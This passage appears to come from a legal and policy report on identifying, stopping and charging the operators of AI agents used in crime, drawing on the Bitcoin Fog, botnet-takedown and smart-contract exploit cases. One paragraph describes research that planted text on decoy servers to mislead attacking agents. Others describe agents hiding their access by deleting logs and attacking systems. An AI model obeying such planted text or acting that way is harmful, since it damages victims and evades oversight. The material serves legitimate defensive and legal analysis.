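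Investigators also found small transfers that looked like tests of the mixer. The transfers began with two bitcoin from an account in Sterlingov's name on 13 October, two weeks before the launch. Most of the cryptocurrency that later reached accounts in his name at several exchanges came from Bitcoin Fog.

Sterlingov has always said that he was a user of Bitcoin Fog, not its operator. That would explain the money he later received from it, since every user receives money from a mixer. It is a much weaker explanation for the web address, because an ordinary customer has no reason to pay for a service's web address before the service exists, or to send test payments through it. The payment evidence is weakest at its second step, where the 36 bitcoin left Mt. Gox for an outside address. In principle, Sterlingov could have sold them to a stranger who then set up the mixer. The note in his Google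 account makes that unlikely, but a prosecutor without the note would need the shared network address to rule it out.

Three of the services whose records Beckett used shut down between 2013 and 2017, but the investigators could still use their files years later. An agent's host may not keep its logs nearly as long.

### The challenge to the tracing

Two parts of the evidence needed experts. The first was the map of which bitcoin addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. Every bitcoin payment is public, but the addresses have no names on them. When one payment draws on several addresses, the sender normally needs the secret key to each, so analysts assume that the addresses have one owner and group them into a cluster. The assumption fails if several people combine their payments in one transaction, as they can through coinjoin services. The government's experts used Reactor, a commercial program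 from Chainalysis that builds these clusters and attaches names to them.

According to Fortune (2024), the defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, called Chainalysis' conclusions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. Sterlingov's lawyer called Reactor "junk science". CoinDesk reported in 2023 that Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, one of the government's experts, had testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for Reactor's accuracy. Sterlingov also wanted to examine the details of the method himself. In a ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court accepted the government's concern about this, reasoning that each disclosure of how investigators trace bitcoin helps people evade them.

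Judge Randolph Moss held several days of hearings under *Daubert* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs. On 29 February 2024 he allowed both government experts to rely on Reactor, as Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains. The case contained a small test of the clusters. In 2019 undercover investigators twice sent bitcoin through the mixer, and each time both the deposit and the withdrawal connected to addresses that analysts had already assigned to Bitcoin Fog. These two successes are somewhat reassuring but cannot establish a low error rate.

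A jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts in March 2024. That November the court sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $400 million, according to Willkie's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced to twelve years in prison for money laundering* (2024).

The second dispute was about identifying the person. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, one of the three judges asked about an expert's conclusion that the same user was "likely" behind the accounts that shared a network address. *Sterlingov Appeal*, a report by L33tz and Baydakova for an outlet hostile to the prosecution, quotes the exchange. The government answered that the logins were only a minute apart, and that on another occasion someone had logged in to Sterlingov's account, then to one linked to Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's again. The judge was not satisfied and said, "Likely is a comparative term". Nobody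 had told the jury how often two strangers would share an address by chance, and the defence argued that the address probably belonged to a VPN, which many customers would have shared.

The prosecution replied that the payments for the web address were unrelated to the network address. L33tz and Baydakova dispute this because the payment trail runs through accounts that investigators had connected using network addresses.

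On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit affirmed Sterlingov's conviction in case No. 24-3161. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable and upheld Washington as the trial venue. Appeal courts usually overturn a trial judge's decision on expert evidence only if the judge abused their discretion, so the ruling gives investigators no error rate to cite in the next case, and the judge's question about chance still matters.

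### How likely is a match to be right?

Suppose one person among 1,000,000 candidates ran an agent that committed a crime. A tracing method always flags the right person, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Even with this low error rate, it produces about 1,000 false matches and one true one, so a person it flags has roughly a 0.1% chance of being the culprit.

Now add two more links, say a payment and a login pattern, each of which an innocent person would match 1% of the time. The payment cuts the 1,000 false matches to 10, and the login pattern cuts the 10 to 0.1 on average. The probability that someone who matches on all three is the culprit is

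1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%.

About one in eleven such people would still be innocent, which is too many under most interpretations of proof beyond reasonable doubt. One more link of the same quality would raise the probability of guilt to about 99.9%.

The calculation multiplies the two 1% figures, which is correct only if the links are independent, and they may not be. If the payment record and the login record both point to the same person because both passed through one shared VPN address, an innocent person who matches on the first is much more likely than usual to match on the second. The table shows how this dependence changes the result.

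| Share of innocent people matching on payment who also match on login | Average number of false matches | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent links) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 100% (the same fact counted twice) | 10 | 9% |

A fairly modest connection between the links, in the second row, reduces a strong case to about even odds, so it mattered whether the payment evidence against Sterlingov was independent of the network evidence. The note in his Google account was valuable for the same reason. Investigators found it by searching his files, and sharing a VPN address could not explain its presence there.

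In Sterlingov's case, an expert could have estimated the missing figure from the exchanges' login records by counting how often accounts belonging to different known people shared an address within a minute. Lawyers can still dispute what such a figure means. In 2023, a Boston jury convicted the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin of trading on stolen earnings reports. On appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice had to defend its expert's use of a "trillion", partly against an objection based on the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In the example above, with the tracing method alone, the first chance is 0.1% and the second is 99.9%.

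The arithmetic also works only if the culprit is among the candidates. If the candidates are an exchange's customers and the culprit used a stolen account, every match is false, no matter how many links there are.

### Whose fingers were on the keyboard

On 28 September 2026, three days after the Bitcoin Fog ruling, a trial opened in Manhattan over a theft of about $53 million from Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, of exploiting bugs in the contracts in two attacks in April 2021. His lawyers told the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

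Federal authorities announced in February 2025 that they had seized about $31 million from the Uranium Finance theft, but they did not name a suspect then. The following year, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million* announced the indictment of Spalletta, which listed two online aliases, "Cthulhon" and "Jspalletta". Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat* reports that on the trial's first Thursday, the jury saw chat threads in which Spalletta apparently told someone, "I did a crypto heist". In closing arguments, his lawyers challenged the computer fraud charge, arguing that the theft had not "damaged" the exchange.

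Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering on 7 October after about two hours of deliberation. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unknown how much the chats influenced the verdict, but two hours is short for a case where identity was disputed. A confession to a friend also avoids most of the problems with tracing, because it ties the act directly to a person, provided the prosecution can prove who wrote it.

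The keyboard defence would need to change in a case about an agent. Nobody is at the keyboard while the agent works, so the prosecution has to identify whoever gave it the goal, possibly days earlier and from another device. Timing evidence like that used against Sterlingov is also weaker. Two logins a minute apart suggest one person at one desk, but an agent service could log in to accounts for 50 different customers in the same minute from the same address. One proposed remedy is agent identifiers, which would tie each agent to a registered operator.

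Operators give an agent its goal in ordinary language, often through an account they also use for other things, and this leaves evidence that older software rarely captured. Someone who has an agent probe a hospital's login page may use the same account to improve a CV or draft a letter to a landlord. With a warrant for the account's contents, investigators could read both requests. A careful criminal would keep separate accounts, but the person behind Bitcoin Fog was careful too, and the government still found the payment for the site's web address.

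## Stopping agents that are still running: lessons from botnet takedowns

An agent can do a great deal of damage within days, so investigators may have to stop it before they know whose it is. Bitcoin Fog, by comparison, had been running for almost ten years when police arrested Roman Sterlingov. Investigators have faced the same problem with botnets. Since 2011 American authorities have taken over or shut down many of them, usually while the people in charge were still free.

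### How police take over a botnet

An infected computer regularly checks for instructions. In the simplest design, the malware looks up a domain name and contacts a command server, which might have it send spam or download more malware. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines relay instructions to one another, so police cannot disable the network by seizing one server.

Investigators first study how the malware gets its instructions, then obtain a court order or warrant that allows them to seize the servers and domain names or requires internet companies to redirect the traffic. The infected machines then contact a server controlled by the police or their partners, known as a sinkhole. This cuts off the criminals' control even if the sinkhole sends nothing back, but it can also send a command that stops or deletes the malware. Each machine that connects reveals its network address,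 which internet providers can use to warn the owner.

### Coreflood and GameOver Zeus

Coreflood recorded keystrokes to steal bank passwords and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the Department of Justice announced a civil suit against 13 unidentified defendants, the seizure of five command servers and 29 domain names, and a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut. The order allowed a government server to answer infected computers in the United States with a command that stopped the malware. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

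The government used this power cautiously. It did not read files on the infected machines, owners could opt out, and the FBI planned to uninstall Coreflood only from the computers of victims who had consented in writing. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by 22 April, daily requests from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The government sent no stop command abroad, so the command explains only part of the decline. Without its servers, the malware could not update itself, and antivirus companies caught up with it. Coreflood was also a fairly easy target. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that it was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who was sending its commands.

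GameOver Zeus was much harder to stop, because it was peer-to-peer and its operators fought back. Researchers estimated that it had infected 500,000 to 1 million computers, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* (2014) describes the takedown. On 7 May 2014 Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. Prosecutors obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, on 19 May, and civil court orders on 28 May. Police began seizing servers in seven countries on 30 May, while technicians redirected the infected machines and countered the criminals' attempts to regain control.

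Six weeks later, the Department of Justice told the court that nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. Cutting off the criminals had taken a weekend, but the number of infected computers had dropped by just 31%, because removing the malware depended on hundreds of thousands of owners.

Both operations relied on two civil statutes: 18 U.S.C. 1345, which allows the government to seek an injunction against ongoing fraud, and 18 U.S.C. 2521, which does the same for illegal interception of communications. Prosecutors used them again in 2015 against Dridex, another botnet that stole bank passwords. In the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, they argued that the government, unlike a private plaintiff, need not prove irreparable harm because Congress had already authorised the injunction.

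### One warrant for many districts

The government also had a practical reason for going to the civil courts. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally limited a magistrate judge's warrants to property in the judge's own district. A botnet could have machines in all 94 federal districts, so investigators could need a warrant in each one. Raggi (2015) acknowledged in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* that this burden had given investigators "a strong incentive to rely on civil processes".

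An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect on 1 December 2016. It lets a judge in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred issue a warrant to search computers remotely, inside or outside that district, in two situations. One is where someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location. The other is an investigation of computer damage under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where the damaged machines are in five or more districts. The FBI used the amended rule in April 2017 against Kelihos, a spam botnet.

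In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which organisations use to run their own email, and left web shells on the servers. These are small scripts that let an intruder control a server over the internet. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained. With a warrant from a federal court in Texas, the FBI sent a command through each remaining shell that told the server to delete the shell. The law firm Hunton (2021) notes that the command was designed to delete only the shells. The FBI copied the shells as evidence first, but did not patch the servers or remove intruders who had gone further into a network. It also gave owners no advance notice, according to Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021). The government notified them after the deletion, whereas ten years earlier it had asked for written consent first.

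The operation against Qakbot in August 2023 applied the same approach on a much larger scale. Ransomware gangs used Qakbot to get into victims' networks, and the FBI found about 700,000 infected computers, more than 200,000 of them in the United States. Qakbot encrypted its communications, so investigators used keys they had obtained from its operators' systems. They replaced part of the botnet's control software, locked the operators out and instructed the infected computers to download an uninstaller. The uninstaller removed Qakbot but not other malware that had already got in through it.

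In three operations announced in 2024, the FBI acted against botnets linked to foreign states. It removed malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV botnet, which the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. It deleted files from more than a thousand routers that Russian military intelligence was using and changed their firewall settings to keep the hackers out. In September it took control of a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by a Chinese company. The botnet's operators attacked the FBI's servers in response, but the attack failed.

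### Operation Endgame and the takedowns of 2026

European police launched Operation Endgame in May 2024 against the malware that ransomware gangs use to enter networks. In the first round they arrested four people and took down more than 100 servers, and they have repeated the operation since. A June 2026 round targeted three malware services, including the password stealer StealC (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In November police seized another 102 StealC servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). That round involved nine countries and took 235 servers and 257 domains in total.

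Gootloader's operators spread malware through hacked WordPress sites and sold access to the infected computers to ransomware gangs. According to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), 44 American victims lost about $28.8 million. With court authorisation, the department and the FBI removed the malware from more than 100 servers.

The Sality botnet was taken down on 31 August 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003, though only about 15,000 were still connected. It had no central server. Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed messages. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains that the security company CrowdStrike inserted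 false entries into these lists until the machines lost contact with one another and with the operator. Police seized domains in the United States and Europe that the machines could otherwise have used to download new malware.

### Arrests and comebacks

| Botnet and year of takedown | Size | Arrest by the time of the takedown | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | More than 2 million computers over its lifetime | None | No known return |
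| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | None; Bogachev was in Russia | New variant in July 2014 |
| Dridex, 2015 | More than 100,000 in the US | One, in Cyprus | Back within weeks |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Tens of thousands | One, in Spain | No known return |
| Qakbot, 2023 | About 700,000 | None | New attacks by December 2023 |
| KV, 2023–24 | Hundreds of US routers | None | Active again in 2024 |
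| Sality, 2026 | About 15,000 still connected | None | Too early to tell |

Police had arrested someone in two of these seven cases, and four of the botnets came back in some form. These are famous operations, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. After the GameOver Zeus takedown, a researcher who had helped with it told eWEEK that nothing stopped the criminals from building a new botnet from scratch (*Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*). Sending infected computers an uninstaller does not prevent this either. Police did so in early 2021 through the seized servers of another botnet, Emotet, with the uninstaller set to run that April, but Emotet was back by November.

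Arresting the right person probably makes the most difference. Kelihos had returned after takedowns in 2011 and 2012, but not after Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, in 2017. He pleaded guilty in Connecticut, and the judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served. In the Dridex case, police in Cyprus arrested Andrey Ghinkul while he was on holiday, but others who ran the botnet were apparently in Russia and kept operating it. American prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, in 2025, but he was also in Russia.

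### Agents that depend on a host

Closing an account can stop an agent more completely than seizing a server stops a bot. The Coreflood malware kept recording keystrokes when its servers did not respond. An agent that uses a commercial model needs the model to choose every step, so it can do nothing new once the host revokes its key. But programs it has already started may keep running. An agent at the hospital could have scheduled a program to copy the patient records every night, and that program would run without the model.

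A host usually needs no court order to suspend an account, because its terms of service allow it to. Anthropic banned accounts on its own authority during the 2025 espionage campaign. Investigators can also ask the cloud provider to suspend the agent's server, ask the bank or exchange to freeze its money, and ask victims to change the passwords the agent has stolen.

Replacing an account is far easier than rebuilding a botnet. Qakbot's operators had to infect new computers after the takedown, while an agent's operator may need only another email address and payment method, or a different company's model. Closing accounts one at a time also warns the operator. If the agent uses a stolen API key, the company hosting the model should replace the key without locking out its owner. If the agent's requests come through a reseller, closing the reseller's account cuts off all its customers.

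Microsoft made a similar mistake in 2014, when it obtained a court order to take over domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals were using. By No-IP's count, about 1.8 million of its customers lost service. A host that suspects one customer of a reseller should first ask the reseller to identify and block that customer, unless the danger is immediate or the reseller is complicit.

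If a host refuses to act, American law is less helpful than the botnet cases suggest. Section 1345 applies when "a person is violating or about to violate" the fraud statutes, and section 2521 when someone is illegally intercepting communications. Neither covers hacking as such. Prosecutors can probably call it wire fraud if the data broker's agent tricks hospital staff into handing over their passwords, but they would have a harder argument if it only exploits a software flaw. The difficulty is greater when nobody instructed the agent to commit the crime, since no human may have had the intent that either offence requires. A seizure warrant for the server may still be available, as long as there is probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime.

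### Agents on hijacked servers and private machines

An agent on a hijacked server looks more like a botnet, because the machine belongs to a victim. In the captured-logs case, the attackers ran Claude and Codex on such a server, so Anthropic, OpenAI and the server's owner could each have interrupted the work. The owner's consent is the simplest legal basis for a search. If agents had spread to servers in five or more districts, a single Rule 41 warrant might cover all of them.

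Whether one warrant can cover servers in several districts depends on whether the servers count as "damaged". Under the CFAA, someone damages a computer by corrupting its data or software or by making them unavailable. Installing an agent on someone's server probably qualifies, but reading files through a stolen account may not. An investigation into an agent that only copied records from hospitals in six districts might therefore need six warrants.

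Police would also find it harder to write a stop command. The FBI knew where each Exchange shell was on its server, so the command only had to name that file. An agent may install different tools on each server, give them innocent names and mix them with the owner's files. An examiner might have to search much of the server to remove them.

Agents share one weakness with Coreflood. They may follow instructions from people who have no authority over them. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) planted text on decoy systems to mislead attacking agents and disrupted more than 95% of the attacks in their tests. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may resist such text better. The method has a legal advantage, because a hospital that plants text on its own server does not have to enter anyone else's. The method is not enough on its own, because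 an agent that ignores the text will continue its attack.

If an agent runs on a model downloaded to the operator's own computer, no hosting company can cut it off. Sality had lists of peers that CrowdStrike could corrupt, but a single agent on a laptop may have no such list. Police have to find and seize the laptop or target whatever else the agent needs, such as an internet connection, stolen passwords or a cryptocurrency wallet. If the operator hides the laptop's location, the other part of the Rule 41 amendment allows a judge to authorise software that reveals its real network address, even though nobody knows which district it is in. If the laptop turns out to be abroad, the investigators need help from that country.

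### Innocent owners, damage and lost evidence

Most computers in a botnet belong to people who have done nothing wrong. When the judiciary published the Rule 41 amendment for comment, the American Civil Liberties Union and others argued that warrants for remote searches could not describe each target as specifically as the Fourth Amendment requires. They also objected that investigators only had to make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. Raggi's committee answered that the amendment decided only which judge could consider a warrant, and left the constitutional questions to that judge. One member dissented because judges would decide important privacy questions after hearing only from the government. The majority replied that judges issue warrants to search homes in the same way.

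The dissenter had a point about botnet cases. If police search a suspect's home, the suspect can challenge the warrant at trial, but the innocent owner of an infected router will probably never have a trial. Rule 41 also allows warrants to "seize or copy" information but does not mention deleting it from someone's computer. Judges who signed these warrants have accepted deletion as a form of seizure, but usually without hearing an opposing argument. It helps to publish limits, such as a ban on reading the owner's files, and to give an independent expert a sample of the command to check.

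Remote commands can also cause damage. About 2,000 of the 14,000 computers at the hospital network that reported Coreflood were infected, and a faulty command could have interrupted patient care. The network told the FBI that stopping the malware had let it concentrate on repairs, which is good evidence that a careful command can help. Before the KV operation, the FBI tested its commands on the relevant router models, and restarting a router would undo the protective settings. Commands to stop an agent on a hijacked server may be harder to test, since the agent's files and tools vary from one machine to the next.

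Stopping an agent too early can destroy the evidence needed to identify its operator. Shutting down a server erases its working memory, which may hold encryption keys and the agent's latest instructions. Suddenly closing an account also gives the operator time to wipe a laptop. But waiting lets the crime continue. GameOver Zeus caused more than $100 million in losses between about September 2011 and May 2014, or about $3 million a month. At that rate, the 23 days between copying the servers in Ukraine and starting the seizures cost victims more than $2 million. The delay was probably worth it, because seizing only a few servers would not have stopped a peer-to-peer botnet. For most agents, a delay of a few hours to copy data would be easier to justify than one of three weeks.

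### The order of steps

An investigator who finds an agent still running should normally proceed as follows:

1. Ask whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the agent is interfering with a hospital's patient monitors, the hospital should disconnect it at once, even at the cost of evidence.
2. List everything the agent depends on, including the model, servers, stolen passwords, accounts and money, and find out who controls each one.
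3. Send preservation requests and copy the running servers, including their memory, with the owner's consent or a warrant. Many cloud providers can copy a virtual machine without shutting it down.
4. Obtain the remaining warrants and orders under seal. If the operator is already known, add a sealed charge and plan the arrest and the search of their devices for the same time as the shutdown.
5. Cut off every dependency together, so that the agent cannot move from one account or server to another.
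6. Remove whatever it left behind, such as scheduled tasks and new user accounts. Use the owners' consent where possible and a remote warrant where necessary, with a command that an examiner has tested on a copy.
7. Notify the owners, and watch for the same payment details, tools and instructions on new accounts.

Steps 3 and 4 can take less than a day if the hosts cooperate. If they take longer, investigators can ask victims to change their stolen passwords in the meantime. This limits the harm, and the operator may mistake it for routine security work.

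## Choosing the offence: lessons from smart contract exploits

Once investigators have stopped an agent and found the person behind it, prosecutors have to decide what to charge. For most break-ins and thefts, the options are hacking under the CFAA, wire fraud, identity fraud and money laundering. The prosecution must prove each element of an offence, and an agent makes some elements harder to prove than others. Smart contract cases are the closest precedents because judges have already had to decide in them whether a person can defraud a program.

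### Hacking

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Section 1030(a)(4) applies to someone who gains such access with intent to defraud and obtains something of value. Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage. Its most serious form requires that the defendant knowingly sent a program or command and thereby intentionally damaged a computer without authorisation.

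The leading case on permission is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a bad motive for going through an open gate does not matter. In a footnote, the majority did not decide whether only technical barriers such as passwords count as gates, or whether a contract or policy can close one too.

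In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a charging policy under which prosecutors should not treat a mere breach of a website's terms of service as hacking. The policy makes an exception for rules that bar a person completely from particular files or accounts, and it allows charges against someone who continues after receiving a clear written notice to stop. It also requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, but prosecutors use it to decide which cases to bring.

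When a defendant has used an agent, knowledge of those facts is especially hard to prove. The data broker who asked for a hospital's staff directory did not choose the login page and may not have known there was one. Intent to cause damage is even harder to prove. If the agent deleted the hospital's logs to hide its access, the broker probably did not intend that. A lesser damage offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the prosecution must first prove intentional access without authorisation, which is difficult for the same reason.

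### Wire fraud, identity fraud and money laundering

Wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. 1343, is a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements, carried out through interstate electronic communications. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The defendant must intend to defraud, and the false statement must be material, which the Supreme Court defined in *Neder v. United States* (1999) as capable of influencing the recipient's decision. A statement can be implied. Someone who hands over another person's bank card is claiming to be entitled to use it, even if they say nothing.

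The scheme must aim to obtain money or property. Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the online marketplace OpenSea, bought digital collectibles that he knew the site was about to feature. According to DLA Piper (2025), the trial judge told jurors that confidential information could be property even if it had no commercial value to OpenSea, and that a departure from "fundamental honesty and fair play" could amount to fraud. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected both instructions in July 2025 and vacated the convictions. If an agent lies to a receptionist to get a hospital's internal documents, prosecutors may therefore have to show that the documents had commercial value.

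Using an agent mainly complicates proving intent to defraud. An agent told to find out what a company charges its largest customers might write to the sales desk under an invented customer's name. That statement is false and material, and the price list is valuable, but the operator did not come up with the lie.

Identity fraud under 18 U.S.C. 1028(a)(7) is the knowing use of another person's identifying information, without lawful authority, in connection with a crime. Section 1028A adds a mandatory two years in prison when this happens during certain felonies, including wire fraud and felony hacking. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court required proof under section 1028A that the defendant knew the information belonged to a real person. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), it limited the offence to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime. Knowledge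 is again hard to prove when an agent uses the information. If the agent tries 500 leaked passwords and one works, its operator may never learn whose it was, but an operator who supplied the stolen passwords cannot use that as an excuse.

Money laundering depends on an earlier crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1956, the defendant must conduct a transaction with the proceeds of a listed offence, knowing that the money came from a felony. Wire fraud and CFAA offences are both listed. The version prosecutors use most in cryptocurrency cases also requires the defendant to know that the transaction was designed to hide where the money came from or who owned it. An agent makes this purpose harder to prove, because it may split a sum across several blockchains to save fees, which looks just like an attempt to hide the money. Section 1957 avoids this difficulty because it punishes knowingly moving more than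 $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a financial institution, whatever the reason.

### How an exploit works

Suppose a lending program holds depositors' money and accepts a little-traded token as collateral. It lends up to 80% of the collateral's value, using the token's price on an outside exchange. An attacker owns 5 million tokens worth 10 cents each.

1. The attacker spends $300,000 on the exchange to buy another 1 million tokens. Few people are selling, so the price rises to 50 cents.
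2. The program now values the original 5 million tokens at $2.5 million and offers a loan of up to $2 million.
3. The attacker borrows the $2 million and never repays it. The price falls back to 10 cents, and the program is left with collateral worth $500,000.

The attacker gained $1.3 million without obtaining anyone's password or key, and the program ran exactly as written.

Other exploits take advantage of programming errors. In June 2016 someone took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. The contract sent out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract recorded the first payment. Agents can now find such errors. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, AI models wrote working exploits for about half of 405 contracts that people had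 previously attacked.

Defendants in these cases often argue that "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase in 1999 to describe how software constrains people much as statutes do. In cryptocurrency it became the defence that everyone who uses a contract accepts whatever its code allows, so a trade that the code accepts cannot be a crime. The DAO's terms came close to this position by giving the code priority over any description of it in English.

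No American court has accepted that smart contracts are outside the criminal law, and there seems to be little reason for one to, since the parties to a contract cannot override a statute. Defendants have had much more success with a narrower argument, that the code and the absence of any other rules are evidence of what users promised one another. If users promised nothing, prosecutors may be unable to show that the defendant lied.

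### Ahmed's guilty plea

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, attacked two exchanges on the Solana blockchain in July 2022. In the first attack, he fed false price data to a smart contract, which credited him with about $9 million in unearned fees. He then offered to return all but $1.5 million if the exchange did not go to the police. In the second, he borrowed about $10 million to buy tokens from Nirvana Finance at a price that should have risen as he bought. He sold them back for a profit of about $3.6 million, and Nirvana later closed.

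Ahmed pleaded guilty in December 2023 to one count of computer fraud. In April 2024 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $12.3 million. Prosecutors described it as the first conviction for hacking a smart contract. The conviction has limited value as a precedent because he pleaded guilty, so no judge or jury had to decide whether the code had permitted his trades. The false price data in the first attack would probably have hurt him at trial. The second attack depended much less on any false statement and is closer to the cases that prosecutors have since lost.

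### Eisenberg and the word "borrow"

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on Solana, by a method similar to the one in the example. Using two accounts, he sold himself a large number of contracts that tracked the price of Mango's token, MNGO. He then bought the token on other exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold. One of his accounts now showed a large profit, and he borrowed against it. He later returned about $67 million and said publicly that he had made the rest through a legal trading strategy.

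A jury in Manhattan convicted Avraham Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions because the government had brought the charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that prosecutors could bring the two vacated charges again.

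The wire fraud ruling was about whether Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. Prosecutors relied on two implied statements, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains. They argued that pressing a button marked "borrow" implied that he would repay, and that offering his position as collateral implied that it was valuable. The judge found no evidence that borrowing on Mango involved any duty to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and in his view the button could as easily have been labelled "access collateral". Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral, because the platform had measured that value itself.

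The government appealed, arguing in its brief of 22 December 2025 that the judge had ignored Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. Prosecutors also compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people controlled it and could pause it, as they did after the attack.

The government's argument from the user guide is probably its better one. An appeals court reviewing this kind of acquittal must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict, and a jury could reasonably read the guide to mean that borrowing on Mango was an ordinary loan. The argument about collateral is weaker because the price Mango's software read was the real price at that moment, even though Eisenberg had caused it. As of early December 2026, no Second Circuit decision appeared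 to be public.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million in 12 seconds by targeting "sandwich" bots. These programs watch for someone's pending purchase on Ethereum, buy the same token first, let the purchase push the price up, and sell at the higher price. The profit depends on the order of transactions within a block, the batch that Ethereum adds to its record every 12 seconds. Most validators, the computers that propose and check blocks, use software called MEV-Boost to leave the ordering to specialists. An intermediary known as a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has signed its header, a summary of the block.

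The brothers ran more than a dozen validators. When Ethereum's software selected one to propose a block, they placed eight bait transactions, and the bots lined up large purchases around them. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), the validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers rearranged the block so that the bots bought their tokens and could not resell them. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

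Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, conspiracy and laundering. After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The lawyer Elizabeth Roper called this a "signal that the 'code is law' argument has some validity", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Elizabeth Roper Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek* (2025). But a deadlock shows only that the jurors did not all agree, and their task was to decide the facts of a complicated scheme.

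DL News' *Court dispatch* describes the hearing in early 2026 on the brothers' request that Clarke acquit them. Their lawyer relied on Eisenberg's acquittal and argued that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Clarke asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had imposed on the brothers for the invalid signature operated "like a rule", and the lawyer answered that it was only a disincentive. The question is worth asking of any system that enforces itself, because a payment may punish someone for breaking a rule, as a speeding fine does, or be the fee for something permitted, such as changing a flight, and its size does not show which.

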